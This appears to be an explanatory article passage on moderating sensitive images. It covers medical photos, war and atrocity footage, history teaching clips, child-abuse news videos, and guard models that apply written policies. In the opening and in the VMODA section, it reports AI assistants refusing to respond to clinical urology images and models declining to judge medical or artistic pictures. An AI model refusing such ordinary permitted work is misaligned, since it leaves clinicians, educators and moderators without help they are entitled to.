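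AI assistants also sometimes refuse to respond to clinical images. *An Exploratory Study* tested four assistants on 16 publicly available urology images in May 2025, with one attempt per image. ChatGPT and Grok answered every time, Copilot declined four and Gemini declined all 16. A refusal might reflect caution about medical advice more than concern about nudity.

### What a medical label can hide

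Platforms have reasons not to accept every picture that somebody calls medical. Meta had already seen people use cancer terms to disguise other nudity. A broad exception can also be dangerous if misapplied. The medical policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* exempts medical and educational pictures from its ban on sexualised images of children, a category that includes child nudity. This would protect a paediatric textbook, and Mark's photographs if the system recognised them as medical. But if the system misclassified an abusive picture as medical, that ban would not block it.

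Real doctors can misuse pictures too. *Social media and urology* cites a survey in which 97% of urologists' posts containing surgical or radiological images of patients had no clear statement of consent. Some of those patients may have agreed without the post mentioning it. A medical journal would have required written consent before publishing the same case.

*The Ethics and Responsibilities of Social Media Usage by Plastic Surgeons* reports that 13% of Instagram posts showed identifying features of patients. Those posts attracted more engagement than others, which gives surgeons who want customers a reason to be careless about patients' privacy. Clinical photographs can also be misleading advertisements. Much of the surgical material on Instagram was promotional, and *Posting With Purpose* cites a 2023 study in which 70.8% of before-and-after pictures from leading plastic surgery accounts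 used better lighting, angles or poses for the "after" picture.

Hospitals have to restrict access to clinical photographs even among people with a medical reason to open patient records. *Special Challenges of Sensitive Images*, a paper on how hospitals store such pictures, describes a 15-year-old girl who saw a gynaecologist and also an orthopaedic surgeon about her spine. While showing X-rays to the girl and her mother, the surgeon accidentally opened the gynaecologist's photographs of her genitals. The girl, who had said she didn't want her mother to see that part of her body during clinic visits, was distressed. Another patient in the paper asked the hospital to tag photographs of her bare abdomen as nudity because she considered them sensitive, which a classifier could not have determined from the pictures.

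## How are war photographs, news and history-teaching images judged?

News photographs have to reach the public to be useful, unlike a patient's photographs, which a hospital can keep private. Pictures of war often show injured, captured or dead people who never agreed to appear in them, but they may also be the best evidence of what was done to those people. Platforms have removed many such pictures, sometimes because their software or reviewers made a mistake and sometimes because their rules made no exception for news.

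### The napalm photograph

In August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted a famous 1972 war photograph on Facebook. It shows a girl, Kim Phuc, running naked and screaming from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The photograph won a Pulitzer Prize for Nick Ut of the Associated Press, though who took it has been disputed since 2025. Facebook removed the photograph as a "display of nudity", according to KQED's *After Facebook Censored Iconic Photo, Norwegian Newspaper Pushed Back*.

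The rule banned pictures of naked children, as Fortune (2016) reported. Egeland then posted a link to an article in which Kim Phuc said the removal was wrong. Facebook deleted that post too and suspended his account.

Facebook next asked Norway's largest newspaper, *Aftenposten*, to "either remove or pixelize" the photograph, then deleted the post before the staff could do either, according to CBLDF (2016), an American legal fund that defends comics against censorship. On 9 September the editor-in-chief, Espen Egil Hansen, refused to comply in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the front page. Fortune reported that Facebook also removed the picture from the account of Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg.

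Facebook reversed its decision the same day. It said that because of the picture's "status as an iconic image of historical importance", the value of letting people share it outweighed the value of protecting the community by removing it. According to Fortune, a senior executive said at the end of October that Facebook would begin to allow more content it would previously have removed.

The first removal was probably correct under the rule as written, since the photograph does show a naked child. A more accurate classifier would have removed it too. Facebook's reason for restoring it is easy to automate, because a company that has accepted one famous photograph can use hash matching to protect every copy. But that reason doesn't help new photographs. Hansen raised this problem in his letter when he told Zuckerberg to imagine a new war in which barrel bombs or nerve gas injured children. He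 asked whether Facebook would again suppress the pictures because a few people might take offence or a paedophile might see pornography in them.

In October 2023, Instagram and Facebook also mistook war photographs for sexual content, removing images that reportedly showed the bombing of a hospital in Gaza (Biddle, 2023, *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It’s Too Sexual*).

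### The disappearance of Syrian footage

The kind of war Hansen described was already happening in Syria. Witnesses there had uploaded huge numbers of videos to YouTube. Investigators relied on them because the attack sites were, as the Columbia Journalism Review notes, extremely dangerous even for experienced journalists and aid agencies. In the summer of 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to look for extremist and violent videos, and channels that documented the war started to disappear.

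Reports differ on how many channels YouTube shut down. The Intercept (2017) wrote that it had shut down 900 groups and individuals almost overnight. The New Arab reported about 180 channels, citing Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of crimes by all sides. Al-Khatib found the 180 by reviewing about 900 groups and individuals, so The Intercept probably misread the same research.

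The Intercept's list of losses included a channel run by Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using online material, and videos from Airwars, which tracks the toll of air strikes. YouTube also deleted the account of activists who documented abuses by the Islamic State group in Raqqa, and later restored it with the Syrian Archive's help, according to TRT World. In CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017), Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, blamed an imperfect system rather than malice. YouTube acknowledged it sometimes makes "the wrong call".

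The best figures come from groups that copied material before it disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) includes counts from the Syrian Archive, its sister project for Yemen, and the links in Human Rights Watch's own reports.

| Material checked in 2020 | Items | No longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 12% |
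| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 8% |
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 11% |

These percentages don't show how often platforms wrongly removed footage. Some people delete their own videos or make them private, and Human Rights Watch could rarely tell from the error messages why a video was unavailable. Some of the removed videos may also have broken a reasonable rule. But the table also leaves out videos that software blocked at upload, because the archives could only check what they had already saved.

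The Syrian Archive checks its links every month. In Taipei Times (2020), a member of the group said that the rate of takedowns had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13% to 20%, although that is an increase of about half. In March 2020 YouTube had announced that its systems would remove some content without human review during the pandemic. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that automation was partly responsible. YouTube had previously said that a person checked each video flagged as extremist before removing it, so human reviewers may have made some of the earlier mistakes.

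Appeals reveal only some of these mistakes. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook restored 22,900 posts after their owners appealed and another 199,200 without any appeal. It had removed all of them as terrorist propaganda. Successful appeals accounted for only about 10% of the restored posts.

### Evidence for investigators

Courts have already used this kind of footage. In 2017 and 2018 the International Criminal Court issued two arrest warrants for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in a Libyan armed group, over the alleged killing of 33 people. It relied largely on seven videos from social media, some of which al-Werfalli's own unit had posted. A Swedish court sentenced a Syrian man, Haisam Omar Sakhanh, to life in prison in 2017 after investigators recognised him in a video of rebels executing seven captured soldiers. In 2020, Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten convictions in four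 European countries in cases involving photos or videos from social media.

When an armed unit posts a video of killings it committed to boast about them, a platform is right to remove the post, but a prosecutor still needs the video. Better classifiers wouldn't solve this problem, because evidence can be lost even when a post is correctly removed. Investigators need the platform to keep a copy and give them access to it.

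Investigators have sometimes recovered lost footage by luck. In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat found an unusually clear video of an air strike in Yemen that, according to Amnesty International, had killed at least 55 civilians. When he tried to watch it again the next day, it was gone, and YouTube did not give him a copy. In 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had saved one.

National police can usually obtain removed content with a warrant or court order. The International Criminal Court can't compel American companies to hand it over, so it has asked police in member countries to make requests on its behalf. Investigators also must know a video exists before they can ask for it. A European officer told Human Rights Watch that a deleted post usually leaves traces in other people's comments, but a video that software blocks at upload may leave none.

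Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive of removed material with restricted access. This resembles the locked room in the Kinsey case, since investigators could study a video without a platform having to show it to everyone. The archive would also suit footage that humiliates victims, which may be important evidence but unsuitable for public display.

It is hard to tell what platforms now preserve. In 2023 Meta told the Oversight Board that it kept all rule-breaking content for one year. That is short for war-crimes cases, because investigations often begin years after the event. Meta was then finishing a new approach to preserving possible evidence of atrocities, and it later briefed the Board on the details. But according to the Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), Meta has published nothing showing that it carried out the Board's recommendations on preservation. Meta may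 be saving more than it did in 2023, but victims and prosecutors can't check what it saves or for how long.

### Two videos from October and November 2023

The one-year figure comes from the Oversight Board's December 2023 decisions on the Al-Shifa hospital video and the video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. A classifier removed the hospital video, and hash matching removed the hostage video.

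Meta had removed the hospital video under a ban on showing internal organs outside a medical setting. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not be sure that any organs were visible. Meta said that even if they were, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. Reviewers did not have that option under the detailed rule.

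The Board thought Meta's lowered threshold for graphic content, which was still in force on 11 December, might have contributed to the removal. But the classifiers had "a high confidence level" when Meta rejected the user's appeal, so Meta might have removed the video even under the old threshold.

Meta originally banned the hostage video to protect the hostages' dignity and because it worried that people would use the footage to celebrate Hamas. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages that week, and many people feared that livestreamed executions would follow. The Oversight Board accepted the ban, noting that the Geneva Conventions protect hostages from "public curiosity" and that spreading such videos can be part of a strategy to threaten a government.

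But the woman's family used the video to campaign for her release, and other people shared similar footage to rebut denials that the atrocities had happened. The argument from dignity weakened once the people closest to a hostage wanted the public to see her. A family's wishes can therefore be better evidence than a stranger's caption, although an absent hostage can't confirm that she agrees with her family.

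Meta restored both videos behind warning screens, limited them to adults and stopped Instagram and Facebook from recommending them. The Board accepted the screens but not the ban on recommendations, noting that the two measures serve separate functions. It considered reducing the posts' reach disproportionate because only adults could see them and they raised awareness of matters of very high public interest. Meta didn't have to change this practice. In a reply quoted by PBS, it noted that the Board had made no recommendations and said it would take no further action.

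### The decisions of 2026

In 2026 the Oversight Board reviewed six more graphic videos that Meta had removed. The Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) covers four of them. The other two came from Iran, where the authorities had violently suppressed protests in January and shut down internet access. Meta reversed all six removals after the Board asked about them.

| Video | Meta's reason for restoring it |
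|---|---|
| People burned in a gas-truck explosion in Mexico City | No redness, blistering or weeping fluid was visible |
| Naked victims, apparently of the same explosion | The picture darkened when it focused on the injuries |
| News report on a tortured Ukrainian soldier whose throat had been cut | The wound appeared in still images, which Meta allows for adults behind a screen |
| Dermatology teacher's video of skin peeling from a hand | The exposed flesh was only at the surface |
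| Dead and injured people in a Tehran hospital | The caption raised awareness, and the bodies were in bags in a medical setting |
| Bodies in morgues in Mashhad, Iran | The same as for the Tehran video |

The Board presented the first four as awareness-raising posts, but Meta's reasons for restoring them were about what the pictures showed. A classifier that recognized images more accurately and applied a more exact version of the rule could have made the same decisions without any information about why the videos were posted. The purpose clearly influenced the verdict only in the Iranian cases, where Meta also relied on the setting and the body bags. Many removals that look like failures to understand context may therefore be recognition errors, which are easier to fix.

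The Iranian cases also show how delay can make a post less useful. The user who posted the Mashhad video wanted to help people find the bodies of missing relatives. The Oversight Board noted that such posts have much of their value in the hours and days after the events. Both users posted in February, about a month after the deaths, and the Board published its decision on 1 September.

These six posts show that the problem continued after the 2023 decisions, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the Board chose them from cases in which Meta had already admitted a mistake. One cause is that Meta still removes such videos by default and lets only specialist teams make an exception for awareness-raising. The Board thinks newer AI models might be better at recognising why somebody has posted graphic material, but it wants Meta to collect and publish evidence before anyone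 relies on this.

### Archive film in the classroom

Scott Allsop, who taught history at an international school in Romania, lost his whole YouTube channel. He had collected about 120 historical clips for teachers and students, covering the past thousand years. Roughly a tenth were about Nazi Germany, according to posts by Allsop quoted by Tubefilter.

On 5 June 2019 YouTube announced a ban on videos that glorify Nazi ideology or deny events such as the Holocaust (Abril, 2019, *YouTube Finally Bans Supremacist Videos After 14 Years. What Took So Long?*). It terminated Allsop's channel the same day. Its email accused him of posting "content that promotes hatred or violence against members of a protected group", according to The Times of Israel's *YouTube’s new policy blocks history teachers from uploading Hitler archive clips*. Allsop thought YouTube had terminated the channel because it included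 propaganda speeches by Nazi leaders. YouTube restored the channel after an appeal.

Roberts reports in *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'* that Allsop knew of two other history teachers whose channels YouTube had suspended. The policy also angered some people who had campaigned for it, Dwoskin (2019) reports in *How YouTube Erased History in its Battle Against White Supremacy*.

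Clips used to teach history are difficult to judge because some, such as a filmed Nazi speech, are hate propaganda. The film's makers meant it to persuade people, while a teacher shows it so that students can understand and criticise it. If the teacher uploads the original film without commentary, neither the picture nor the sound reveals this purpose. Narration would make the purpose clearer, but it would also make the clip less useful for a lesson in which students have to analyse the source themselves.

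The rest of the channel was much better evidence of the uploader's purpose. A person who posts about a dozen Nazi clips among more than a hundred on other periods is probably teaching history. YouTube could have considered that before it terminated the channel, and the termination also removed all the clips on other periods.

### When the victims are children

A teacher's or journalist's good purpose does not always keep a picture online, particularly when it shows an abused child. Meta removed from Facebook a documentary by the broadcaster Voice of America that identified child victims of sexual abuse and murder in Pakistan in the 1990s. In *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024), a majority of the Oversight Board decided that Meta should have left the film up because of its news value.

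The Oversight Board's *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children* (2025) considered two more recent news posts. In one, from India, a teacher repeatedly hit a boy and appeared to pull at his turban. The boy's face was blurred most of the time, but the teacher and the other pupils were visible. In the other, from France, a teacher hit a very young child, who fell to the ground. The person who posted it had blurred every face. Both captions gave the location and mentioned efforts to hold someone accountable.

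Meta banned images of non-sexual child abuse regardless of why people shared them, so both posts broke its rule. It eventually allowed the French video, because the parents' lawyer had shared it with local media and the faces were blurred. It kept the Indian one down because there was no sign of consent, and because people in the area might recognise the boy from the teacher and the school.

A majority of the Board wanted both videos to stay up for adults behind warning screens. They thought strangers were unlikely to identify the children and that the videos could help expose violence in schools. In South Asia, such videos have led to rescues, arrests and disciplinary action. A minority thought removal was the only way to protect the children. They argued that classmates and neighbours might recognise a child despite the blurring, that the videos could retraumatise or shame the children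 for years, and that journalists could report the abuse in words. They also pointed out that parents who consent now can't know what their child will want later.

The minority's argument about consent is strong, especially for very young children, but its claim that words are enough is weaker. The Board cited evidence that images provoke stronger reactions than written accounts, and officials can more easily deny an incident that nobody has seen. The majority has the better case for the French video, in which every face was blurred. The Indian video is harder to decide because local people could more easily identify the boy from the visible teacher and classmates.

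The Board recommended a standing exception for reporting, condemnation and awareness-raising, as long as viewers are unlikely to be able to identify the child. Meta already had an exception for videos of police officers or soldiers abusing children, and it applied even when the child could be identified. The alternative is Meta's general allowance for newsworthy posts, which the company used only 32 times between June 2023 and June 2024. In *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children Bundle* (2025), last updated that September, Meta said it was still considering the recommended exception.

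The Board had also encouraged Meta to give users a tool for blurring faces in videos. Meta did not offer one at the time of the 2025 decision, although it was technically feasible. Such a tool would be useful because it could make a beaten child harder to recognise, which a caption explaining why somebody posted the video can't do.

### What a warning screen can solve

A warning screen works well when the main concern is that someone will see a disturbing picture without wanting to. A person who has survived a similar attack can avoid the image, and other adults can still see it. An age limit also protects children, if the platform knows which users are children. Together, the two measures dealt with most of the reasons for removing the Al-Shifa video.

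In an earlier case, the Board decided that Meta should not have put a warning screen on a photograph that showed a body lying on the ground far from the camera, with no visible face or clear signs of violence.

A warning screen does much less for the person in the picture, because every adult who clicks can still see the victim. Blurring, restricted archives and removal at a family's request protect dignity better. Meta will remove images of a violent death if a relative asks. That seems reasonable, but families' wishes can conflict. One family in Mashhad might need a morgue video to find a relative, while another might recognise a body in it and want the video taken down.

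Warning screens also work poorly for propaganda. A kidnapper who wants to frighten a government can still reach everyone who clicks through, and supporters probably will. A screen doesn't correct a false description either. In 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an air strike near Mosul and described the target as a car-bomb factory. An Iraqi man, Bassim Razzo, recognised the buildings as his and his brother's homes. The strike had killed four members of his family. The most misleading part of the video, which was filmed from an aircraft, was its caption. The coalition took it down in November 2016 after a journalist asked about the strike, but the journalists had kept a copy, which became key to their investigation into civilian deaths.

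## How can purpose be written into rules and given to a machine?

A platform can put a warning screen over a picture without knowing why someone posted it. An exception for medicine, news or teaching is harder to apply, because a person or a program first has to recognise the purpose. Platforms word these exceptions differently, and the wording affects how much of the work a machine can do.

### Exceptions in current rules

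YouTube's broad exception depends on whether a video's primary purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic. TikTok also makes exceptions for content in the public interest. Broad wording can protect uses that the rule's writers didn't foresee, but two careful reviewers may disagree about a video's primary purpose.

Meta's nudity rule lists particular contexts and gives each its own result.

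| Context of the nudity | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Breastfeeding or protest (female nipples) | Leaves the post up |
| Medicine or health | Adds a label |
| Famine, genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity | Adds a label and limits the post to adults |
| Satire | May do the same, but needs additional information to decide |

Meta makes allowances where the poster's intent "is clear", so in effect the poster has to prove it. The medium can also override the purpose. Meta removes photographs of explicit sexual activity even in a health context. It can leave up a drawing of the same act for adults, with a label, so a sex educator who knows the rule will use drawings.

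A list like this is easier to turn into instructions for a reviewer or a program than a phrase such as "primary purpose", but it can leave out a legitimate use. Meta's list, for example, leaves out an anatomy lecture that isn't obviously about health.

Bluesky mostly avoids the question of purpose. It has separate labels for pornography, non-sexual nudity, figurative art and graphic media, and users can choose what to do with each. A museum's nude and a clinical photograph can both carry the nudity label without anyone deciding whether they are art or medicine. The software still has to tell nudity from pornography, which is often the hard part, but a wrong label does less damage than a wrongful removal.

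### Exceptions that only specialists apply

Front-line reviewers can apply the medical and breastfeeding exceptions themselves. Other exceptions require escalation to specialist staff. The best-known of these is the newsworthiness allowance, which Meta introduced in October 2016 after the dispute over the napalm photograph. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, before reviewers escalate a post to the Content Policy team, they consider factors such as whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether it has a free press, and whether the post concerns politics. The team then weighs the public interest against the risk of harm.

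Meta documented 44 of these decisions between June 2024 and June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. Six were "scaled" allowances, which can cover many posts, such as every use of a certain phrase. Even so, Meta uses the allowance very rarely compared with its nudity rule, under which it removed roughly 2.9 million Facebook posts in the EU in the first half of 2025.

Meta granted one allowance to a Brazilian federal deputy who posted a short film clip with bare nipples. The post was about a fire at a historic cinema and criticised the government for neglecting the building. Meta cited both the film's artistic value and the political criticism. A film student who posted the same clip to discuss the film could have cited only the film's artistic value, and would probably have had no way to reach the team that could accept that argument.

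The Oversight Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs the factors. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table last updated in August 2026, records that the company will take no further action on this. The Board also wants Meta to publish a nudity exception for bare-chested Indigenous women. The Board thinks the exception should apply only on escalation, where the nudity reflects accepted custom and the post doesn't misrepresent it. Meta was still assessing this request.

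Escalating posts to specialists makes sense for questions that need local knowledge, and it makes an exception harder to abuse. But specialists can only help if a post reaches them. A classifier that deletes a picture automatically doesn't check whether it might be newsworthy, so an escalation-only exception depends on someone noticing the post or on a successful appeal.

### Labels, definitions and thresholds

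The simplest way to make a program account for purpose is to have it look for signs of purpose as well as harm. Google's SafeSearch tool rates how likely a picture is to be medical, separately from how likely it is to be adult, violent or racy. An operator can then write a rule that sends adult pictures with a high medical rating to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

*PolicyShiftGuard* uses a more detailed version of this idea to create the correct answers for its benchmark. Three models describe each picture using a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. Some of these are triggers, such as an exposed nipple, and others are exemptions, such as a medical illustration or a news photograph. The majority answer counts. A short rule then produces the verdict, and the nudity part of the policy for creative communities amounts to this:

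block if (exposed genitals or nipples) and not (artistic or medical)

Anyone can see why such a rule blocked a picture, and an operator can change it without retraining anything. Its weak point is the facts it relies on. All three models agreed on 97.5% of them, but there were 53 facts per picture and most pictures presumably lack most of them, so agreement was easy. The models also judged "medical" from the picture alone, so a clinical photograph in a pornographic advertisement would still look medical and get the exemption.

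Another method is to write the exception into a category's definition. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model whose instructions for one test exclude sumo wrestlers and artworks showing an exposed person from adult content. The same instructions define a separate category, "Woman Breast", to cover any exposed nipple, with no exception for art. A picture can belong to more than one category, so a painted nude could be normal under one definition and a violation under another.

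SafeVision's main policy has a similar flaw. It defines sexual content to include nudity without educational or artistic context, which implies that nudity with such context is acceptable. But another line of the definition includes any visible nipple or genitals, so a model that follows the policy literally would flag an anatomy photograph. An exception in one line doesn't protect a picture that another line forbids, and a model may not infer which line the author meant to take precedence.

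Thresholds can also encode some information about context. Bluesky converts scores from the supplier Hive into its own labels. A hypothetical platform could apply a nudity label above 0.80 but a pornography label only if the score for sexual activity also exceeds 0.90. A nude that scores 0.95 for nudity and 0.10 for sexual activity would get only the nudity label. This takes almost no extra computation once the scores exist, but it still relies on the image alone.

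### Context from outside the picture

The caption is the easiest outside context to obtain, because the user has already supplied it. A program can also read words inside the picture. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts this text, enlarges parts of the image that may contain small details, and uses a vision-language model to describe the objects, the scene and any implied meaning. A language model then compares the text and descriptions with the operator's rules.

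Describing a picture in words makes the process easier to follow, but the description can leave out important details. Bao and colleagues give an example in which a model described two people and the greenery around them but not the harmful detail. In another, a model refused to say whether an image broke a rule against pornography. VMODA therefore collects several descriptions and combines the useful parts, which makes each picture take longer to process. An operator also needs a plan for refusals, since treating them as violations would remove the medical and artistic pictures that models tend to refuse to judge.

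*CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) lets a model choose its own tools. The model reads the policy, identifies what evidence is missing and calls programs that read text, estimate ages from faces or detect nudity, for up to ten steps. A second model then gives a verdict based on the image and the evidence. On UnsafeBench, a public collection of safe and unsafe images, the system scored an F1 of 0.76 for unsafe images. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, the 2024 model behind it, scored 0.54 when given only the policy and the image.

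On a test set made by the LlavaGuard team, CompAgent scored 0.93 and Claude alone scored 0.61. But LlavaGuard, which was one of CompAgent's tools, scored 0.91 by itself, so much of the improvement may have come from LlavaGuard rather than from the planning.

Rules about purpose don't help if the system or the reviewer doesn't receive the whole post. If a lecturer posts a title slide followed by a slide showing a nude, a reviewer who sees only the second slide could remove the post. The Oversight Board recommended that reviewers be able to see every picture in a multiple-image post, even when the software sends them only one. In August 2026, Meta was still assessing whether it could do this.

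The account that posted a picture can be better evidence of purpose than its caption, because anyone can write "for educational use" but an archive of lectures takes years to build. Meta already gives some listed accounts, including certain news outlets, extra human review before it removes their posts. The Board wants Meta to enrol journalists in countries with little media freedom and to set follower requirements that suit the size of the market. Meta has agreed to do part of this. Without such changes, checking who posted a picture mostly protects large organisations and does little for a local reporter or a new teacher. It also can't settle whether a particular post is acceptable, because a hospital's account can publish a photograph without the patient's consent.

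Provenance metadata records where a file came from and how it has been edited. The Board has urged Meta to show users metadata in one such standard, Content Credentials, wherever it exists, and Meta is doing so in part. A reliable record could show that a war photograph came from a news agency's camera rather than an image generator. It would not show why a user posted the photograph, and someone celebrating the deaths could post the same file with its credentials intact. Taking a screenshot can also remove the metadata.

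### Training a model to follow a policy

An operator can change a vision-language model's rules by editing text, but many models respond to the picture and largely ignore the rules. Developers have tried several kinds of training to correct this.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) gives its model a policy with nine categories, each with a list of what an image should not show and a list of what it can show. An operator can move a line from one list to the other, for example to allow nudity in medical teaching, or can declare a whole category acceptable. The model outputs a rating, a category and a short explanation.

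People labelled the training images under a standard policy. The team then took images labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to allow the category each image violated, and changed the label to safe. The same image now appeared with opposite labels, so the model had to use the policy to get both right. In other examples, the team rewrote the policy to allow up to three unrelated categories and kept the original label. Without these examples, a model could have learned that any relaxed category means "safe".

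The larger version of LlavaGuard reached a balanced accuracy of 91% on the team's test set, compared with 61% for the same model before training and 73% for GPT-4o. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so a model can't score well by favouring the more common answer.

The test of policy changes was weaker. Every change turned an unsafe image into a safe one, so a model that called everything safe would pass. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision came close to doing that, catching fewer than 1% of the unsafe images under the normal policy, yet its published scores imply that it got 100% of the policy changes right. LlavaGuard's scores imply that it got about 89% right, and it also caught 91% of the unsafe images, so it wasn't just calling everything safe. But the test doesn't show that LlavaGuard can handle a narrow exception such as nudity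 for teaching.

SafeVision used a much larger training set, with more than 500,000 images. Each image had six different questions and answers, so that the model would keep its general ability to describe pictures and follow instructions. After each round of training, the developers used GPT-4o to examine the model's mistakes, and it could add to the policy when an image fell outside the existing definitions. Several models then filtered out images that no longer fitted their labels, and the cycle began again. Later training penalised a wrong verdict more heavily than a clumsy explanation.

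Xu and colleagues report that their model reached 92.0% accuracy on their own main test, against 83.4% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, a test assembled by other researchers, the difference was about one percentage point. To test flexibility, they gave the model definitions of eight new harmful categories, such as alcohol and gambling, with a few written examples. This measured whether the model could learn to forbid something new, but not whether it could allow a normally forbidden picture for a good purpose.

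Piao, Yan and colleagues found in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that training on a single policy can destroy this flexibility. When they trained a model in the ordinary way on a policy that allowed everything, it scored 100% under that policy and zero under each of four stricter ones. Their method, SafeGuard-VL, separates recognising harmful content from judging it. The model first learns to describe such content accurately, then practises giving verdicts under a written policy, and a program rewards verdicts that match the correct label.

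In one example, the policy allows firearms in historical or educational displays. An earlier guard model flagged a museum exhibit anyway, while SafeGuard-VL let it through. Results across five policies were less encouraging. The version trained only with rewards averaged 45.6, slightly worse than the untrained model's 48.7. Training it on pairs of nearly identical safe and unsafe pictures raised the average to 49.4. The complete method improved much more on UnsafeBench, from 41.7 to 72.2, but the policy there stays the same, so the model mostly got better at recognising harmful pictures.

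### Learning from pairs of policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* attacks the remaining problem directly. Besides the benchmark, it describes a guard model that learns from matched pairs, in which the picture is the same but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. In the first stage of training, the developers shuffle the order and names of the rules so that the model can't rely on their position. The second stage uses 1,908 pairs and adds this penalty:

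penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block is the model's score for "violation" under the policy that blocks the picture, s_allow is its score under the policy that allows it, and m is the minimum gap the developers want between them. Suppose m is 1. If the scores are 2.5 and 0.8, the gap is 1.7 and there is no penalty. If they are 2.5 and 2.3, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8. A model that scores the picture based on a visible nipple and ignores the policy gives the same score under both policies, so the penalty is 1.

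The developers also measured how often a model gets both halves of a pair right. Some of the results are below, averaged over policies like those used in training and policies the model had never seen.

| Model | F1 | Both verdicts right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the untrained base) | 0.21 | 4.8% | 273 ms |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained only with rewards | 0.51 | 4.0% | 154 ms |
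| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.36 | 4.5% | 134 ms |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 45.5% | 1,038 ms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 50.6% | 5,964 ms |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.77 | 72.1% | 164 ms |

SafeGuard-VL had a much higher F1 than the untrained base but was no better at changing its verdict when the policy changed, which matches its developers' figures. PolicyShiftGuard's improvement seems to come from the pair penalty. Without it, the second stage of training lowered the model's F1 from 0.73 to 0.59.

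PolicyShiftGuard's lead is smaller than the averages suggest. On the unseen policies, it gave the right verdict 69.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, although it more often got both halves of a pair right. The policies were also short, structured and in English, unlike many real ones.

More importantly for the question of purpose, the model received no captions, so it did not learn to distinguish a lecturer from a pornographer who posts the same picture on the same service, under the same policy. It did learn that a museum's archive and a children's service have different rules, which is useful to a company that runs both.

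### One picture with two captions

The following example is invented, including its scores and verdicts. A platform bans visible female nipples except in posts made for medicine or teaching. Two users, a lecturer and an advertiser, post the same clinical photograph of a breast, with a measuring scale along one edge of the image. The lecturer's caption is "Surface anatomy, week 4", and the advertiser's is "Want to see the rest of me? Link below".

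| Method | Lecturer's post | Advertiser's post |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and medical scores from the picture | Allow | Allow (wrong) |
| Guard model with the picture and the policy | Allow | Allow (wrong) |
| Vision-language model with the picture, policy and caption | Allow | Remove |

The scoring method gives the picture 0.96 for nudity and 0.80 for medical content, and the platform's rule exempts anything above 0.70 for medical content. If both users crop out the measuring scale, the medical score might fall to 0.40. The method would then correctly remove the advertiser's post but also remove the lecturer's by mistake.

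The guard model can respond to a new policy. If the platform becomes a service for children and bans all nudity, the model should remove both posts, regardless of their captions.

Only the vision-language model can give the two posts different verdicts under one policy. It might still fail if the captions were in a language it handles poorly, or if its verdict depended only on the nipple in the image. If the advertiser copied the lecturer's caption, the model could not distinguish the posts unless it also had information about the accounts.

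### Speed, privacy and reasons

Xu and colleagues timed SafeVision at 65 milliseconds per image when it gave only a label and 313 milliseconds when it added an explanation. A platform that checked ten million images a day, one at a time on each graphics card, would need about 8 cards for labels and 37 for explanations. The published prompt for the faster mode contains no policy, only a question about the image's category, so an operator who wants to change the rules by editing the policy text presumably needs the slower mode.

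Systems that plan, call tools or write several descriptions take even longer, so they are better suited to doubtful cases than to every upload. But a fast image-only classifier then selects the doubtful cases. If it classifies the lecturer's photograph with high confidence, the slower system that could read the caption never runs.

Extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve verdicts either. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports that its 7B model reached an F1 of 0.64 when trained on examples with written reasoning, and 0.73 when trained on the same examples without it. Reasoning did help a general model, Qwen3.5-35B, raising the share of pairs it got fully right from 18.6% to 29.8%, but its time per image rose from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds.

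The methods also give a user very different reasons for a removal. A rule based on scores can give the exact reason, such as "medical content 0.40, required 0.70", but that would not help a lecturer much. PolicyShiftGuard names only the category that the picture violated. LlavaGuard writes readable explanations, and people who checked a sample agreed with 81% of them. However, it gives its rating first, so the explanation can't have influenced the rating and may only be a plausible defence of it. CompAgent records which tools it used and what they found, which would give a reviewer more to check on appeal.

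Giving a classifier more context often means collecting more information about people. A caption is already part of the post, but an account's history can reveal a person's health, religion or politics. The messages that Mark, the San Francisco father, exchanged with his son's clinic would have explained the photographs, but few parents would want a company to search their medical correspondence routinely. Provenance records can also endanger people, for example by identifying the person who filmed a morgue in Iran. A platform can reduce some of these risks by running an open model such as LlavaGuard on its own computers, which avoids sending patients' photographs to another company.

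## Do current vision-language models apply context correctly?

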